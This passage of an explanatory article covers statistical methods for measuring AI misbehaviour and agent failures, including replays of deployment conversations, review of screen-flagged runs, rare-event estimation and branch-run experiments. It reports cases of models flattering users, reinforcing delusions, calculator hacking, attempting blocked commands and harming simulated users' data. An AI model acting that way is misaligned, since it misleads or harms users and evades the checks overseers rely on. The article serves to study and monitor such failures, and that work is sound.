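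Even a 2.5-fold effect of traffic could mislead someone who only compares rates before and after an update. For a typical category, the rate varied more between weeks under a single model than between successive models. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI makes to the model's instructions between releases.

### Users, tools and harm

The replay ends after one reply, so it can't show how users react. Their reactions can expose failures, and *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses them to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had looked for. If a new model flatters people more, they may also return more often and ask for more flattery, and the old conversations don't contain those messages. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the predictions, but this is weak evidence about effects that build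 up over weeks. The old conversations also contain the old model's replies, which may steer the new model.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls that change files or contact other systems. An unreleased model doing this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 runs based on coding work by OpenAI employees. The simulator could consult the original run, the code at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge saw a real and a simulated version of each run and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. However, GPT-5.4 served as both judge and simulator, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes.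 The replay also still covers only one turn.

The rate of misbehaviour also does not measure how much harm results. In the mental health category, ten replies that reinforce one person's delusional beliefs count the same as one such reply to each of ten people. A new model could also produce fewer of these replies overall but more of them to users who were already in distress. Prior distress is also the confounder in studies of chatbot harm.

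Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the replay with 100,000 public ones from WildChat. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the replay identified which of two models misbehaved less in 63.9% of comparisons. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the others. WildChat's short conversations from 2023 and 2024 contain little agentic work.

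### When reviewers see only flagged runs

In a replay, every reply in a random sample is graded. In daily use, a company may instead have people or expensive models review only the runs that an automatic screen flagged. The outcomes of the other runs remain unknown, and an analyst who counts them as harmless will underestimate the base rate of harm.

Suppose the screen flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 runs, and reviewers confirm that 500 of those are bad. They also review a random 5% of the other 990,000 runs, or 49,500, and find 5 bad ones. Since they reviewed 1 in 20 of the unflagged runs, the screen missed an estimated 5 × 20 = 100 bad runs. It therefore caught 500 of about 600 bad runs, or about 83%.

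The weight of 20 is an inverse-probability weight. In general, if *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a bad run and 0 for any other, and π<sub>i</sub> is the run's chance of review, the estimated total is

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

This gives 500/1 + 5/0.05 = 600. The estimate is right on average, because a bad run with a 5% chance of review adds 20 to the total one time in twenty. A single sample can still be far off, since finding five bad runs is compatible with an expected number between about 1.6 and 11.7. The screen may therefore have missed anywhere from 32 to 233 bad runs.

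Without the random sample, behaviours that trigger flags look more dangerous than they are. Suppose the screen checks for attempts to run a blocked command, which occur in 200,000 of the million runs. Such attempts appear in 400 of the 500 bad runs the screen caught, but in only one of the five bad runs in the random sample.

| How the analyst counts | Bad runs with the behaviour | Bad runs without it | Risk ratio |
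|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged runs count as harmless | 400 of 200,000 | 100 of 800,000 | 16 |
| Flagged runs plus the weighted sample | 420 of 200,000 | 180 of 800,000 | 9.3 |

The screen missed 80 of the 180 bad runs without the behaviour but only 20 of the 420 with it. Counting the missed runs as harmless therefore lowers the rate much more for runs without the behaviour than for runs with it. The corrected ratio is still rough. It would be 8 if none of the five sampled bad runs contained a blocked command, and 11 if two did.

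Analysing only the flagged runs would not solve the problem. If 8,000 of them contain a blocked command, 2,000 do not, and 5% of each group are bad, the ratio of the two rates is 1. But the 2,000 were flagged for some other warning sign, so they are not typical of runs without a blocked command. Challenging Prompts have a similar weakness. OpenAI chose them because they had caused trouble before, so they can show how a model copes with such prompts, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

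According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it further reviews a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen.

Reviewers can get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by sampling suspicious runs more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), also from Pinterest, uses a risk score to set each item's chance of selection but never treats the score as a label. In the example, suppose that 90 of the 100 missed runs are among the 50,000 unflagged runs with the highest scores. If reviewers use half of their 49,500 reviews on that group and weight each group separately, the standard error of the estimated number of missed runs falls from about 44 to about 22. But weighting can't correct for runs that had no chance of selection. Deployment Simulation leaves out business customers, temporary chats,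 conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data, so its rates may not apply to them.

### Outcomes too rare to appear

A sample may contain no bad runs. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if no bad replies turn up in 100,000, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 100,000. If the reviewers in the example had found no bad runs among their 49,500, the screen could still have missed about 60.

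Williams and colleagues used a stricter calculation when they looked for new misbehaviour in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They assumed that their audit would find anything that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 conversations would occur 20 times on average, and at least ten times with 99.5% probability. They found nothing new, and concluded that no new misbehaviour occurred at that rate or higher. However, the main evidence that their audit can find new misbehaviour is calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

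Severe failures may be far rarer. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that even an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 requires around a million samples. A sample that size would yield about ten events and a standard error of about 32% of the estimate.

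*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce this number. It draws replies to a given prompt from a second model that produces harmful ones more often, then weights each reply by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the second. For example, a reply that the second model writes 50 times as often as the original counts as one fiftieth of a reply. The estimate can be badly off if the second model rarely writes some of the harmful replies that the original would write. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* samples from the original model alone and devotes more of its sampling to partly written replies that look informative about the rare event.

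Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations in a similar way, sampling more from those where misbehaviour is likely and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. This would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability or tool if no past conversation gives the model a reason to use it.

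## Changing the behaviour to test whether it causes the failure

A behaviour that predicts failure is worth preventing only if preventing it changes the outcome. Researchers who calculate the preventable fraction assume that it does. To check, they have to change the behaviour and see what happens, which is easier with AI runs than with people. Epidemiologists can't observe the same person both smoking and not smoking for thirty years, so they have to compare smokers with other people, who may differ in ways that nobody recorded. An AI run consists of messages and the state of a computer system, so researchers can copy both after step 20, let one copy continue unchanged, alter the agent's next action in the other, and compare the outcomes. The copies share the task, the model and the first 20 steps, so none of these can explain a difference.

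### Forcing predicates off

*Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) starts from a list of predicates that occur with failure, like the one Liblit's scores produce. Its method, AID, is for programs that fail only some of the time on the same input, often because of timing. AID keeps the predicates that were true in every failed run and in no successful one, and orders them by when they occur, since a cause comes before its effect. It then reruns the program while forcing some of the predicates to behave as they do in successful runs. For example, a lock can stop two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) from using a variable at once.

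Suppose that a server program sometimes crashes, and that three predicates occur in this order whenever it does:

- A: two threads change the same counter at once.
- B: the program is slow to write to its log.
- C: the program reads past the end of a list.

In this invented example, heavy load on the server leads to both A and B. A causes C, and C causes the crash, while B is harmless. AID doesn't know any of this. It starts with the earlier half of the list, rounded up, and works as follows:

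| Round | Forced off | Crash? | Other predicates | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | No | C does not occur | At least one of A and B is a cause |
| 2 | A | No | B still occurs, C does not | A is a cause and B is not |
| 3 | C | No | A and B still occur | C is a cause |

B predicted the crash perfectly because heavy load, which no predicate recorded, was a confounder. In round 2 the log was still slow but the program no longer crashed, which showed that B was harmless without a separate test. With only three predicates, testing them one at a time would also have taken three rounds. Grouping saves more rounds on long lists, because a single round in which the program still crashes rules out every predicate in the group.

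Fariha and colleagues tried AID on six real programs with known failures. In Npgsql, which connects applications to a database, statistical debugging left 14 predicates as possible causes. AID needed five rounds to find the three that caused the failure, while ordinary group testing, which ignores the order of events, could have needed 11. Across the six programs, 292 predicates perfectly separated failed runs from successful ones, but only 29 of them were causes.

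AID assumes that each failure has a single root cause and that blocking it always prevents the failure. If the program fails even once with a predicate forced off, AID rules out that predicate as a cause. This rule would not work for most agents. Suppose skipping the tests raises an agent's failure rate from 20% to 40%. An agent forced to run the tests would still fail one time in five, so AID would wrongly rule out skipping them as a cause. Researchers who study agents therefore have to compare failure rates, which takes many more runs.

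### Lee's comparison of repeated runs

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) claims to show that agents fail because they stray from the usual way of solving a task. The preprint analyses results from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars and spreadsheets. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model both succeeded and failed at least once. Lee could analyse 488 of these.

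For each task, Lee lists the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, counting only runs by models from other families. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this list, divided by the number of different tools in the two combined. If the list has three tools and a run uses two of them plus one other, its adherence is 2/4 = 0.5. The preprint calls the list a "canonical path", but the order of the calls doesn't affect adherence.

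Adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs of the same model on the same task (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). In a logistic regression, a difference of that size was associated with 1.24 times the odds of success, or a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. The association is small but fairly consistent, with the same direction in 56 of 70 tasks.

Lee argues that the association is causal because only chance separates two runs of the same model on the same task. But chance affects everything in a run, not just the choice of tools. Suppose an agent happens to misread a spreadsheet early on. The misreading makes its answer wrong and also leads it to search unusual tools for data it thinks is missing. Making the agent stick to the usual tools would not correct the misreading.

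The timing of the difference is compatible with this explanation. The gap in adherence was 0.012 halfway through the runs, which is not statistically significant, 0.015 at three quarters and 0.039 at the end. Lee interprets this as gradual drift that leads to failure, but runs that have already gone wrong would also end differently from successful ones. In the preprint's example of a failed run, the agent never used the tool that writes the required file, which is almost the same as saying that the run failed.

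Lee also reports that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence would raise their success rate by 8.8 points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. The figure comes from the regression, not from restarting any runs. It assumes that the association is causal and that a restarted run would have the adherence of a successful one. If the low-adherence runs came evenly from the 515 combinations, restarted runs would succeed at about the overall rate of 49%, a gain of only four or five points.

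Lee acknowledges that an unobserved difference between runs could cause both higher adherence and success and leaves an experiment to later work. Without that experiment, the evidence does not justify the word "causal".

### Continuing failed runs from the middle

In the preprint *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used branch runs, which restart an agent partway through a failed run. They had Qwen3.6-27B attempt 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times each, then chose 47 failed runs on tasks it had solved in other attempts. For a given step of a failed run, they restored the files to their state at that point, gave the agent the messages up to then, and let it continue several times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the chance of success from that step.

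If that chance falls between one step and the next, the action in between caused the drop. In one run on a matplotlib task, a file search turned the agent towards the wrong part of the code. Of the 32 continuations started just before the search, 9 succeeded, compared with none of the 32 started just after it. Both sets share the same history up to the search, and only the model's random sampling determined what it did next, so earlier events cannot explain the drop. Lee's comparison does not rule out earlier events, because two whole runs may have diverged in other ways before they use different tools.

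The drops can also be used to check language models that label mistakes. Four OpenAI models read the logs and marked the first mistake in each failed run. At 107 of the 162 marked steps, the estimated chance of success did not fall. Some of these steps came after the run was already lost, and others looked like mistakes but did not reduce the agent's chance of success. However, Shen and colleagues usually ran only 16 continuations on each side of a marked step, so they could easily have missed a drop of ten percentage points.

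They also tested whether restarting helps. For 30 of the failed runs, they found a step from which a fresh start looked better than continuing, then made eight fresh starts, each limited to the number of steps the run had left. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The true advantage is probably smaller, because they chose steps from which continuing had done badly, sometimes in as few as eight attempts, and did not test continuing again with new runs.

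### When interruptions do more harm than good

Vasudev and colleagues tried both responses to their critic's alarms, undoing an action and adding a warning, each with two settings of the critic. The table gives the success rate without the critic, then the range across the four variants.

| Model | Critic's AUROC | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.98 | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
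| GLM-4.7 | 0.97 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.90 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

No variant outperformed the unassisted agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The only gains were small and came on ALFWorld, where agents nearly always failed, so there were few successes that a variant could turn into failures.

In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks with Qwen-3-8B, the agent solved 58 and failed 42 without the critic. The interventions turned 7 of the 42 failures (17%) into successes and 11 of the 58 successes (19%) into failures, for a net loss of 4. By the formula given earlier, interventions at these rates would help only if the failure rate without them were above 0.19/(0.17 + 0.19), or about 53%, and here it was 42%.

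Some of these outcomes would have changed without any intervention. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that choosing the better of two ordinary attempts would raise Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 57% to 68%. So about 11 tasks in 100 must fail on the first attempt and succeed on the second without a critic, and about as many must do the reverse. These chance reversals cancel out in the overall success rate but inflate both the rescue rate and the spoiling rate, so a threshold calculated from one set of tasks may be wrong for tasks with a different failure rate. Repeating each attempt several times, with and without the intervention, would separate its effect from chance.

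The preprint's pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA are hard to reconcile with the success rates. For GLM-4.7, the counts are 58 rescued runs and 13 spoiled ones, which would be a clear gain. For MiniMax-M2.1, they are 61 rescued and 62 spoiled, which would be almost no change. Yet according to the text, interventions spoiled 7.3 of MiniMax-M2.1's runs for every one they rescued. The success rates are the safer evidence because they directly compare the agent with and without the critic.

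A further test suggests that much of the damage came from interrupting the agent at all, regardless of what the critic predicted. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the success rate was 57% without interruptions, 51% when the critic chose when to interrupt, 49% when interruptions were equally frequent but random, and 53% when they came only after step 5. Vasudev and colleagues traced the spoiled runs to interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one case, the agent knew which star of the television series "Roseanne" appears in the film "Scream 2", but after repeated alarms it kept searching until it ran out of steps without answering. Early stopping is also worthwhile only with a very good predictor, one with a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 or more in replays by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues.

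### Five ways to continue after an error

An agent's code can fail halfway, for example after adding an item to a shopping cart but before placing the order. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026, preprint) studied what agents do next in AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, payment and messaging apps. The outcome it measures is an unwanted change to the user's data or orders, which is closer to harm than a failed test, although the users are simulated.

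Most of the study is observational. Trofimov and Novikov took a random sample of 200 recorded cases and replayed them to see how the databases changed. In 143 cases they could confirm that the code had taken partial effect and could judge what followed. The agent then did harm in 30 of these, repeating an action in 20, deleting something in 4 and making a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, in 6. Weighted to represent all 1,917 recorded cases, the rate of harm is 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). They do not claim the partial failure was the only cause, since an agent can also order the wrong product when nothing has gone wrong before.

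In a separate pilot, the researchers tested a standard remedy for repeated actions. The agent gives each operation an identifier, and if it reuses an identifier, the software returns the earlier result instead of repeating the operation. They replayed 17 cases up to and including the error, then had the model gpt-oss-20b continue from that point under different conditions.

| Condition | Cases | Harmful continuations |
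|---|---|---|
| No identifiers | 17 | 6 |
| Identifiers recorded but not enforced | 17 | 6 or 7 |
| Repeated identifiers blocked | 17 | 5 |
| Correct identifiers supplied for the failed code | 10 | 4 |
| Repeats blocked and identifiers compulsory | 17 | 7 |

Making identifiers compulsory changed the agent's behaviour but did not reduce harm. When identifiers were optional, 503 of 823 requests to change data bypassed the system, compared with none of 184 when they were compulsory. But the agent often gave a repeated operation a new identifier, so the software did not recognise it as a repeat. Identifiers also can't prevent an agent from ordering the wrong product the first time.

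The pilot is too small to show that identifiers are useless. Compulsory and optional identifiers gave different results in only two cases, and the compulsory ones did worse in both. Two differences would point the same way half the time by chance. Even if every difference went the same way, it would take at least six to get a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

Trofimov and Novikov also warn that the pilot's counts do not estimate prevalence. They chose ten of the 17 cases because the original agent went on to do harm, and they tested only one model with one prompt. Six harmful continuations out of 17 therefore do not mean that 35% of such recoveries go wrong. The 24.6% comes from a random sample, so this warning does not apply to it, but 77 of the 143 cases behind that figure came from a single set-up of gpt-oss-20b.

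### Randomness between continuations

Two continuations from the same point can end differently even if nobody changes anything. Trofimov and Novikov found variation even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word. A single pair of continuations is therefore weak evidence of a behaviour's effect. With 32 continuations from each of two points and a success rate of about 30%, the two rates have to differ by more than roughly 22 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance variation. Averaging over many branching points can reveal smaller effects, although the analysis has to treat the continuations from each point as a cluster.

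Branching therefore takes a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations for each failed run. Even so, when they simulated their procedure on the curves they had measured, it identified the exact step that did the most damage in only 28% of trials. In 30 of the 47 failed runs, no single step accounted for at least half of the loss. Almost a third of the continuations reached the step limit, so a late fall in the chance of success may partly reflect having too few steps left.

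### Instructed and spontaneous behaviour

Researchers often change a behaviour by telling the agent to do something, but the message may also affect the agent in other ways. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Testing one warning therefore does not show what effect a different warning would have.

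A behaviour may also differ depending on whether the agent chooses it or is told to do it. An agent that decides to run the tests may already suspect a particular error and know what to look for, whereas one that runs them on instruction may ignore the result. An experiment that adds the instruction measures the instruction's effect, which is what a developer planning to add it needs to know. It does not show whether testing explains the success of agents that test without being told.

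Researchers can use branching to study spontaneous behaviour by letting the agent choose its next action many times from the same point. They can then compare the continuations in which it ran the tests with those in which it did not. The shared history rules out earlier differences, but any reasoning the agent wrote along with its choice may still affect the outcome.

### Systems that cannot be reset

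To make a faithful copy of a run, researchers must copy everything the agent can affect. Shen and colleagues worked in closed environments without network access, but could still rebuild only 74% of their runs exactly because some programs printed different values each time. If an agent has sent an email or paid a bill, researchers can't restore the world to its earlier state.

If researchers restore only part of an agent's situation, such as by resetting the database but leaving a later success message in the log, they may measure the effect of the mismatch instead of the behaviour they meant to study. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Koul and colleagues (2026) stopped agents in AppWorld just after the agents had changed a database. They separately varied whether the change was present and whether the message to the agent reported success.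 When the change was missing, agents completed 45% of tasks if the message reported a failure and 28% if it reported success.

Conversations with people are even harder to branch. Researchers can have a chatbot write two replies to the same message, but they can't show each reply to a separate copy of the same person. To find out whether a reply harms people, they need a randomised trial, like the one that compared text and voice.
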